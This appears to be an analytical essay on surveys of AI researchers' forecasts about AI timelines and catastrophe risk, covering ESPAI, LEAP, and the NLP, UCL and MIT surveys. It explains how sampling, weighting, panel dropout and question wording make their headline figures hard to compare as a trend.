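The date for the whole field moved by two years and the date for continuing members by 14. The 12 years by which newcomers appear to have brought the field's date forward may reflect a difference in the question's wording. The new authors gave dates for "human-level" machines, which do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. The panel gave dates for HLMI as ESPAI defines it. The "human-level" standard is easier to meet, so the new wording alone could have produced earlier dates. The team could have measured that effect by giving the old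 wording to a random half of the new authors.

### The 2% estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome

In 2019 the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI. The mean was 7%, down from 9% in 2016. The five answer options had nearly the same wording, but most of the 373 people who answered in 2019 were new authors thinking about "human-level" machines. A machine that outperforms a typical worker at most tasks may seem less dangerous than one that outperforms everyone at everything.

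The 2019 data are consistent with such an effect but can't establish it. *Forecasting AI Progress* scores the outcomes from 2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad", then averages each person's scores, weighted by the probability the person gave each outcome. People who saw the older definition scored 0.15 lower than people who saw the new one, with a margin of error of about 0.20. The difference could also reflect who was asked, since only re-contacted respondents saw the older definition.

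The panel offers a cleaner comparison because 68 people answered this question in both years with the same definition. Their average score fell by 0.006, almost no change, while the score for all respondents rose by 0.09. That rise was not significant, and the new definition may have caused some of it. If the rise reflects a real change in opinion, the field became slightly more hopeful while the average view of those who stayed in the survey barely changed.

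The score is also too coarse to show what happened to the "extremely bad" answers. Its margin of error for the 68 people is about 0.18. If each of them had moved three percentage points from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", the score would have risen by only 0.12. A fall in the panel's "extremely bad" answers from 5% to 2% could therefore have gone undetected. Until someone calculates the change in that answer for each of the 68, the 2% doesn't belong on a trend line with ESPAI's 5%.

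### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel chooses and weights experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025, it has sent panel members new questions roughly once a month. In the first three waves, 339 experts gave complete forecasts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. LEAP also includes members of the American public and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

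Murphy and colleagues looked for prominent people whom policymakers might consult. Their sources included highly cited authors, top-rated conference papers, contributors to the most advanced AI models and staff of policy institutes. When too few people joined, they extended their lists from 1,773 names to 4,013. About 7% of those people (280) completed at least one survey, ranging from 3.5% for the industry list to 11% for the policy list. Invited experts could also recommend others, which added 172 invitations.

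Unlike ESPAI's headline results, LEAP's are weighted. The team rakes its experts to match the original lists on experience, age, gender, continent, education, work at a top AI lab and ties to effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a common concern. It also gives the four fields equal weight. People found through the later lists or through recommendations count in the results but don't affect the weighting targets.

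| | Original lists | Wave 1 respondents | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

If the respondents had all come from the original lists, people with ties to effective altruism would have been (28 ÷ 14) ÷ (72 ÷ 86) = 2.4 times as likely to join as everyone else, and people at top labs only 40% as likely. Recommendations and the later lists may explain some of these gaps, and joining LEAP takes far more commitment than filling in one ESPAI questionnaire. Still, the first ratio is well above the 1.5 that seemed a reasonable guess for ESPAI, and it shows that differences this large can occur for a trait closely connected with views on AI.

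This trait is also more practical for weighting than prior thought about AI risk, because the team can look for it among people who never reply. The evidence for it includes funding ties, public endorsements and work on AI safety, as well as what people say about themselves. Murphy and colleagues found that weighting this group down to its share of the lists did not meaningfully change the overall results. That finding covers the first three waves, which did not include the catastrophe questions LEAP asked in 2026.

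### How many LEAP members stay

The paper says that expert completions fell by 23% between the first and second waves and by 4% between the second and third, but both figures probably describe the whole panel, including the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts. If that were a fall of 23%, wave 1 would have had about 360 experts, but only 339 completed any of the three waves. The number of experts therefore fell by at most 18% between the first two waves. Between the second and third, the paper's figures for each field imply a fall of about 5%.

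In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both wave 1 and wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026. Since 399 people had completed any of the first three waves, at least 66% of those who answered wave 1 also answered wave 8. In the 2019 survey, 24% of the 2016 respondents replied again, but after three years instead of nine months. Payment probably also helps LEAP, which offers experts $2,000 for a full year of about twelve surveys.

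LEAP later added people to reach enough respondents, but these additions were not a fresh sample of the current field. The team would need to draw a new sample at intervals to include people who have become prominent since 2025.

### What changed among continuing LEAP members

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first repeat of a wave 1 question. Members forecast the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, spreading their probability over the levels of a scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", level 8 a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The scale covers both good and bad changes, so a higher answer does not necessarily mean more worry.

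| Continuing members | Average level, wave 1 | Average level, wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes come from comparing the same people's answers, so neither newcomers nor dropout can have produced them. They don't show how much individual forecasts moved in each direction. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

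The post gives no margin of error, but we can estimate a rough one from these percentages. If individual changes follow a bell curve with 26% of them larger than one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9. At least 204 of the 264 continuing members were experts, since LEAP began with 60 superforecasters. The margin on the experts' average change is then about 0.12, or somewhat more with weighting, so the rise of 0.20 is unlikely to be due to chance. Repeated questioning could still explain it. By wave 8 these members had received seven earlier surveys, and LEAP's questions come with background information and past data.

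To compare this with the change among all experts, let S be the average for continuing members, L the wave 1 average for people who later left, and J the wave 8 average for people who joined. Then

total change = (S₈ − S₁) + l × (S₁ − L) + j × (J − S₈)

where l is the leavers' share of wave 1 and j is the joiners' share of wave 8. For example, if leavers made up 20% of wave 1 and averaged 7.5, and nobody joined, the total would rise by 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.27. About a quarter of that rise would come from dropout.

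The published results give only the first term. For all experts, they give a different statistic, the average probability that AI will be at least a technology of the millennium, which rose from 32% in wave 1 to 35% in wave 8. The results for all experts and for continuing members therefore moved in the same direction, but one change is in percentage points and the other is in levels, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The institute could complete the calculation by publishing the average level for all experts in each wave.

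The post gives a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but no earlier LEAP answer to compare it with. The catastrophe questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, also have no earlier LEAP answers for comparison. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. Later answers can be compared with these figures to look for a trend, though the outcome differs from the one in ESPAI.

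Asking about each scenario separately will be useful if LEAP repeats the questions. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 10% under rapid progress and 2% under the only other scenario, and keeps both estimates the same between waves. If the expert raises the probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, the overall risk rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, even though the expert considers AI no more dangerous in either scenario. A panel could measure this effect directly by asking the same people about the scenarios and the risks in each wave.

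### Adding fresh respondents at each wave

A combined design keeps a panel and also draws a fresh sample of the current field at every wave. In an invented example, wave 1 samples 1,000 researchers, and 40% of them are worried. In wave 2, 500 of the 1,000 answer again, and the team also surveys 1,000 new people from an up-to-date list. Of the new people, 700 were already in the field at wave 1 and 300 have entered it since.

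| | Worried, wave 1 | Worried, wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members who answered again | 42% | 48% |
| Panel members who dropped out | 38% | unknown |
| Fresh sample, established researchers | not surveyed | 44% |
| Fresh sample, newcomers | not surveyed | 54% |

The fresh sample's total is 0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 54 = 47%, seven points above wave 1. Four of those points come from established researchers, whose share of worried respondents rose from 40% to 44%. The other three come from newcomers, who make up 30% of the field and are ten points more likely to be worried. This split assumes that the people who left the field had typical views. The team can use the panel to check that assumption, because it can still contact members who no longer publish.

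The panel alone would have given an estimated rise of six points among established researchers, instead of four. Its continuing members were two points more worried than average at the start and four points more worried than other established researchers at the end. The extra two points could come from repeated questioning, or from dropout if people whose worry had grown were more willing to continue.

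To tell these apart, the team could stop surveying a random half of the panel for several waves and then survey everyone. Both halves joined in the same way, so a difference between their answers would come from the extra surveys, provided that about as many people in each half still responded. The design can't remove participation bias that affects the panel and the fresh samples alike.

ESPAI already draws a large fresh sample for each wave, so it would only need to add the panel. If 24% of the 1,580 respondents from 2024 replied again, as in 2019, the team would have about 380 pairs of answers. With 12% of people moving up and 8% down, the margin of error on the change would be 4.5 points, as large as the rise between 2023 and 2024. If two-thirds replied, as in LEAP, the margin would be 2.7 points.

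## Surveys that define an AI expert differently

Most surveys of AI experts run only once, and each team decides for itself who counts as an expert and what to ask. Headline figures sorted by date can look like a trend, but the differences between them may come from who was surveyed and what they were asked.

Four such surveys have produced figures about catastrophe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, analysed answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), led by MIT FutureTech, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts of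 catastrophes from specialists and from people with strong forecasting records.

| Survey | Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP survey | May–June 2022 | 36% | Share who find an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible |
| Persuasion tournament | Report from 2023 | 3% | AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 |
| UCL survey | June–July 2024 | 3.4% | Share of answers naming existential risk as the main worry |
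| MIT study | September–November 2025 | 21.5% | Mean probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 |

The NLP and UCL figures are shares of people or answers, while the other two are probabilities, and no two rows describe the same outcome. Reading them as one series would make concern appear to collapse after 2022 and then rise sixfold. Sorting by publication date would add another error, because the UCL paper came out 20 months after its survey closed.

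The Australian trade site IDM reports the tournament's 3% figure for human extinction this century alongside the MIT finding that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the MIT finding, a financial loss of $100 billion within five years is enough to count as a catastrophe. IDM names both outcomes, but a reader who remembers only the percentages could conclude that the danger had more than tripled.

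Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 US AI experts doesn't fit in the table. As O'Donovan and colleagues describe it, Pew asked how positive people felt about AI's effects on various parts of society, and who should govern AI. The experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Such optimism can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report in the preprint of the NLP paper that 32% of the respondents who expected their field to have a good effect on the world still found an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of those who didn't expect a good effect.

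### Who qualifies as an expert

| | NLP survey | UCL survey | MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| To qualify | Two papers at the field's main venues in three years | One preprint in four AI categories, January 2020 to February 2024 | Two years in a relevant job, or three contributions on AI governance and risk |
| Recruitment | Open advertising and personal emails | Emails to 99,516 authors chosen at random | Invitations, referrals, outreach and a self-nomination form |
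| Number analysed | 327 | 4,260 | 272 |
| Weighting | None, with reasons given | None reported | None reported, suggested for future work |

These definitions include very different people. For example, someone with twenty preprints on image recognition qualifies only for the UCL survey, while a policy adviser who has worked on AI risk at a think tank for two years but published nothing qualifies only for the MIT study.

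The MIT definition also selects people by a trait closely tied to their opinions, because it defines experts as people who work on harms from AI. Most of them would presumably choose one of the top two answers to ESPAI's question about prior thought. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Each person rated only the risks they knew best, which may be the ones that worry them most. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

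The team invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels where it could count invitations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 participants, 40% of the total, came through channels where nobody knows how many people had the chance to join, so no one could calculate a response rate for them or weight them to a list.

The MIT study also differs from an ordinary survey in using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see other people's ratings and reasons before revising their own. Its final figures therefore include the effect of that exchange, whereas ESPAI's respondents answer alone.

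### Why the NLP team chose not to reweight

The NLP survey's target population was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) venues in the previous three years. Publication records listed 6,323 such people. The team advertised the survey on Twitter, in an email to ACL members, and with flyers and stickers at a conference. It also wrote personally to 568 of the most published authors and promised $10 to charity for each respondent. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met the definition, about 5% of the target population. This isn't a response rate, because nobody knows how many of the 6,323 saw an advertisement.

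Michael and colleagues compared their respondents with the ACL's published figures. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Women made up 25% of respondents, close to the 24% at an ACL conference in 2017.

The team considered correcting for such gaps but decided against it. It had no demographic data on its target population, only on ACL members, who are a different group and include many students. It had too few respondents from Asia, so giving them more weight would mostly amplify noise. It also suspected that those who did reply were unlike other researchers in Asia, in which case this could increase the bias.

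An illustrative calculation supports this decision. Post-stratifying the 327 respondents to ACL membership by three regions would give respondents in the United States a weight of 0.60, those in Asia and the Pacific 3.25, and everyone else 1.15. The effective sample size would fall to about 217. The roughly 26 respondents in Asia and the Pacific would supply 26% of the result, and the margin of error on their answer would be about plus or minus 18 points. If their answer differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the weighting would move the total by 3.6 points, but a gap of almost 20 points could arise by chance.

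The survey also has an unusual check on whether worried people were more likely to take part. It asked respondents to predict how many people in the target population would agree with each statement. For the catastrophe statement, the average prediction was 37%, and 36% of respondents agreed. If respondents know their colleagues' views, the sample was probably not much more worried than the field. But they also predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, and only 17% did, so their predictions are weak evidence about the people who didn't reply.

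The 36% is hard to compare with a probability in any case. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that it was "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They had no neutral option and were told to choose "weakly agree" even if they leaned only slightly that way, so someone who agreed might have had a 1% or a 30% chance in mind. The percentage also excludes anyone who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer.

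According to Michael and colleagues, some respondents would have agreed if the catastrophe had been less extreme, and others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who described themselves as belonging to an under-represented minority (53%). Weighting by gender would change almost nothing, because the share of women already matched the benchmark. The team had no benchmark for minority status, which is a self-description.

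### What the 3% in the UCL survey measures

The claim that only 3% of AI researchers put existential risk first comes from the UCL survey. AI Impacts compares the same survey's 4% response rate with ESPAI's 15%. The survey AI Impacts describes had a sample 53% larger than ESPAI's 2,778 and excluded about 20% of completed surveys, which matches the UCL paper's figures of 4,260 analysed out of 5,318 completed.

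The two teams calculate the response rate differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those emailed, 5.3% completed it and 4.3% were included in the final analysis. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 13.2% of those contacted finished, about two and a half times the completion rate in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. Unlike ESPAI's team, O'Donovan and colleagues did not pay respondents.

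The UCL team's 2026 paper names the four categories it used on the preprint repository arXiv, and gives the dates it covered and the number of authors it found (165,226). AI Impacts' further complaint that the team's choice of population was not transparent doesn't fit these details. AI Impacts is right, though, that the team reports no attempt to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues say only that some self-selection is likely.

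The 3% comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, or about 126. Even the largest category, malicious use, appeared in only 10.6%.

The boundaries between categories affect the figure. ESPAI's direct question covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction, but the UCL team coded disempowerment separately.

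| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Together, these categories cover between 4.0% of answers, if they overlap as much as possible, and 12.0%, if they don't overlap at all. Even 12% is far below the share of ESPAI respondents who give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

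### Why few name a risk that many rate at 10%

The two results are compatible. People asked for one main worry choose among all the harms they can think of, and they may weigh how soon a harm will come as well as how bad it would be. A researcher who thinks AI is already spreading misinformation and sees a 10% chance of extinction at some point can answer "misinformation" in the UCL survey and "10%" in ESPAI.

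The share of researchers who name a risk as their main worry is only a lower limit on the share who consider it substantial. If the 3.4% who named existential risk in the UCL survey would all give it at least a 10% chance, the total share of researchers who would do so could be anywhere from 3.4% to 100%. The UCL survey ran between ESPAI's 2023 and 2024 waves, in which 46.5% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If the two surveys had reached the same kinds of people, about one in 14 of the researchers who gave at least a 10% chance would have named existential risk as their main worry.

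Surveys that ask both kinds of question show the same pattern. In ESPAI's 2024 wave, far more respondents thought false information deserved serious concern than thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, although the median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10% on the generally worded question. In the MIT study, all the experts chose their three main concerns from the 24 risks, and only 23.5% chose the centralisation of power. The experts who rated that risk gave it an average 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

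O'Donovan and colleagues take their result as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people will use it. Their data support the claim that existential risk is not most researchers' first priority. Grace partly agrees, writing in the AI Impacts FAQ that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues than about extinction. But the 3% figure is not evidence that few researchers consider extinction a serious possibility.

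### The argument over asking for probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues also object to ESPAI's approach as a whole. They argue that it treats researchers as having special access to the future. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science, and leaves no room for people who think about risk in other terms. They add that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk, and they cite research in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed.

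In the AI Impacts FAQ, which the UCL paper cites, Grace grants that the forecasts are unreliable, since answers shift with the phrasing of the questions and researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be some way off. She gives two reasons for asking anyway. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough guesses can disprove that. Governments also can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on some view of its benefits and harms. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates that need more careful analysis.

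This is a good defence of a limited claim. When about half of respondents give at least 10%, worry about extinction clearly extends beyond a handful of them, even if the individual numbers are poor forecasts. The charge that ESPAI hides diversity also seems overstated, because its published answers range from 0% to well above 50% and it covers other harms, such as misinformation and inequality.

The critics have a better case about uncertainty, because a single percentage doesn't show whether a researcher has thought hard and settled on 10% or has no idea. Other surveys record the difference. Respondents to the NLP survey could call a question ill-posed or say that they knew too little, and experts in the MIT study were asked to spread 100 points over five levels of harm. ESPAI could use either method for a random part of its sample and still compare the remaining answers with those from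 earlier waves.

The critics could also point to the experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which people gave far lower estimates when the question included example odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. It also says it knows of no one who has observed the effect again. The reply makes simple rounding an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish which format better captures what people believe.

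### Could weights align any two of these surveys?

An analyst can align two surveys by reweighting only if both recorded a group variable in the same way, sampled people from every group, and asked at least one question in common. The pairs of surveys below come closest to meeting these conditions.

| Pair | Possible group variables | Overlap between populations | Closest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
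| NLP and UCL | Gender, sector, country | Large, since UCL's list includes authors of language research | Whether a catastrophe is plausible; main worry |
| UCL and MIT | Gender, sector, region | Some researchers who publish on AI risk | One worry in the person's own words; three from a list of 24 |
| Pew and UCL | None needed if UCL's sample is cut to the US | Probably some US researchers | How positive AI's effects will be; balance of risks and benefits |
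| Tournament and MIT | Field of expertise | Specialists, but few generalist forecasters | Chance of a catastrophe by 2030, with different thresholds |

The NLP and UCL surveys have the most in common. Their respondents already work in similar sectors, with 73% of NLP respondents in academia and 77% of UCL respondents in universities or research organisations. Women were 25% of the NLP sample and 18% of the UCL sample, so matching UCL to NLP on gender would give each woman in the UCL sample a weight of 25 ÷ 18 = 1.39. Even if only women had named existential risk, this weighting would raise the UCL figure for existential risk from 3.4% to only 4.7%.

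With any set of weights that average 1, a reweighted share can't exceed the original share multiplied by the largest weight. The people who named existential risk would need an average weight of 10.6 to raise their share from 3.4% to the NLP survey's 36%. Even if the numbers matched, the first would still be the share who named existential risk as their main worry and the second the share who find a catastrophe plausible, because weights only change how much each answer counts.

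The persuasion tournament and the MIT study both produced probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they defined catastrophe differently. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The MIT study required only one million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues put the figures from forecasting tournaments at between 0.01% and 0.35%, against 21.5% for the highest-rated risk in their own MIT study. Any event that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so the same person could answer 0.35% to the first question and 21.5% to the second without contradiction. The sixty-fold gap is therefore no evidence that the two groups disagree, or that anyone changed their mind between the two studies.

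An analyst can't match the mix of people either. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over generalist forecasters, and they note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than generalists do. If the MIT sample contains no generalist forecasters, the only possible comparison is between specialists, and the difference in thresholds would remain.

ESPAI and the tournament have the most similar questions. ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years, while the tournament's AI experts gave 3% for extinction by 2100. ESPAI's outcome is broader and its period is longer, so its figure should be at least as high even if the two groups had identical views.

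Two different questions can be linked only if some people answer both. Suppose 1,000 researchers answered UCL's open question and ESPAI's question about extinction. In this invented example, 95% of those who name existential risk also give it at least a 10% chance, compared with 45% of everyone else. Applied to the UCL results, these rates give

0.034 × 95 + 0.966 × 45 = 46.7%

Even this link would be of little use for measuring a trend. If the share naming existential risk doubled to 6.8%, the estimate would rise by only 1.7 points, to 48.4%. Nearly all of the total comes from people who named something else, so the result depends on whether the 45% figure for that group has changed, and the analyst would have to ask ESPAI's question again to find out.
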